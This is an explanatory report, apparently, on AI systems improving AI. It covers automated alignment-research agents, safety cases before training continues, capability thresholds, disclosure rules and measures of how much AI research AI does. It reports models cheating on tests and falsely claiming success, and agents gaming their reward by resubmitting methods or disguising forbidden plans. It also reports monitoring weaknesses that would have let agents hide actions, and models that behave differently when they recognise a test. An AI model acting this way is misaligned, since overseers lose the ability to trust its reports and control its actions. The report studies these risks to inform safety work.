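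Science normally corrects such mistakes over time, as when physics abandoned the idea of an ether that carries light waves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this, because the first clear sign of an error might be a dangerous model already in use. Their case is largely theoretical, and they don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in human and AI research. They cite evidence that current models misreport their work under pressure. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily.

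Full automation is rare so far. Chen, Wang and Qu found that in nearly all the papers they surveyed, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. They see the greatest risk in systems that improve without human review and can also change their own standard of what counts as better.

### Loops that improve safety

The same methods can also make models safer, at least where someone can measure the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied this in August 2026 with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, the process ran as follows:

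1. Four agents reviewed the literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or learned from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it.
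5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values over three to five tests. The geometric mean of 0.8 and 0 is 0, so a method had to help on every test. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

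For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and did better than the untrained model in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. When the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over.

About 74% of the 1,601 proposed methods trained the target model on its own outputs. For sycophancy, 98% did, with the model writing answers that did not give in to the user and then training on them. This is good evidence that self-generated data can improve a model's behaviour without a stronger model to imitate. However, people still set the direction by building the tests and deciding which behaviour was wrong.

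The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven faults they worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after a trial. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, which exaggerates its quality, as with the designs from Genesys. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest people should choose the tests and refine the methods agents find.

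In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet produced a set of 2,400 examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet had optimised for this audit, so the two versions may differ more in ordinary use.

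The agents also tried to game their own reward. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Agents also copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan, and some did more than one of these things. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that the true rate could differ for a model that was.

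These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because the agents worked on faults with existing tests. If nobody has described a fault, the agents have no test results to improve. The study didn't test whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model in a self-training loop would go through next.

### Safety cases before training continues

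Most safety rules used to apply when a company was ready to release a model, but a self-training loop can cause harm earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls it an "aspirational north star" and doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

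Several of OpenAI's guidelines address the problems of the loop. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean training data with agents as well as by hand, avoid rewarding reward hacks, and keep tamper-proof transcripts of agents' work. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people checking that reasoning for cheating would find less of it.

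IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. If a model turns out to be misaligned, developers should be able to trace everything they used it for, including generating data and grading other models. Tracking provenance through the whole loop in this way would help to undo the damage from a faulty checker as well as a faulty generator.

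The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Taken literally, they would not apply to a developer who fine-tuned a model on stored generated text, as in EntiGraph, even though such training can also pass on errors and traits.

OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models after the September incident and resumed it on 1 October, this time without internet access. On 22 October two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found during an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

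By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The post also says that frontier training should be done without live internet access. This makes it harder for a model to escape but also cuts off one source of new outside information, so developers have to supply any such information themselves.

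A safety case depends on the quality of its evidence. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that models increasingly recognise artificial tests. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The difference was reassuring in this case, but it shows that behaviour in a test can be a poor measure of behaviour elsewhere. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use.

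### Thresholds and disclosure

Some companies set capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards. A draft safety policy from METR lists automated AI research as a dangerous capability because it could advance AI faster than safety measures can keep up. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

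At the High level, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework also requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release the model. A self-training loop that runs inside the company could therefore do a great deal before it triggered the stronger requirement. These levels may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

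The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's 2025 template, companies state whether they trained on AI-generated data, what type of data it was, and which models generated it. They can do this without explaining how the data was checked or what share of it was wrong, so outsiders can learn from the summary that a loop exists but little about whether it is safe.

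Internal use gets less attention. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet both Californian and EU law, apply to its released models. They apply to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model might get around human oversight.

### How much of AI research AI now does

How urgent these rules are depends partly on how much AI models already contribute to building their successors. By May 2026, Claude was reportedly writing over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its systems, as Chen, Wang and Qu note. Writing code is only part of research, and people may still have chosen what to build. In September, Anthropic published a narrower measure, saying that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and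 nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

Automating even a large share of research may speed it up only modestly. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster, since 1/(1 − 0.26) is about 1.35. At 80%, it would be five times as fast. In practice, people also have to check the work, and experiments need computing time that better ideas don't always reduce.

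Research becomes self-sustaining if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If each improvement instead leads to another only half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2, so AI's help at most doubles the original progress. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. Anthropic's 26% doesn't settle the question, because it measures who led the work, not how much the work improved the next model. Chen, Wang and Qu consider the most neglected part of the field to be measuring self-improvement well enough for governance.
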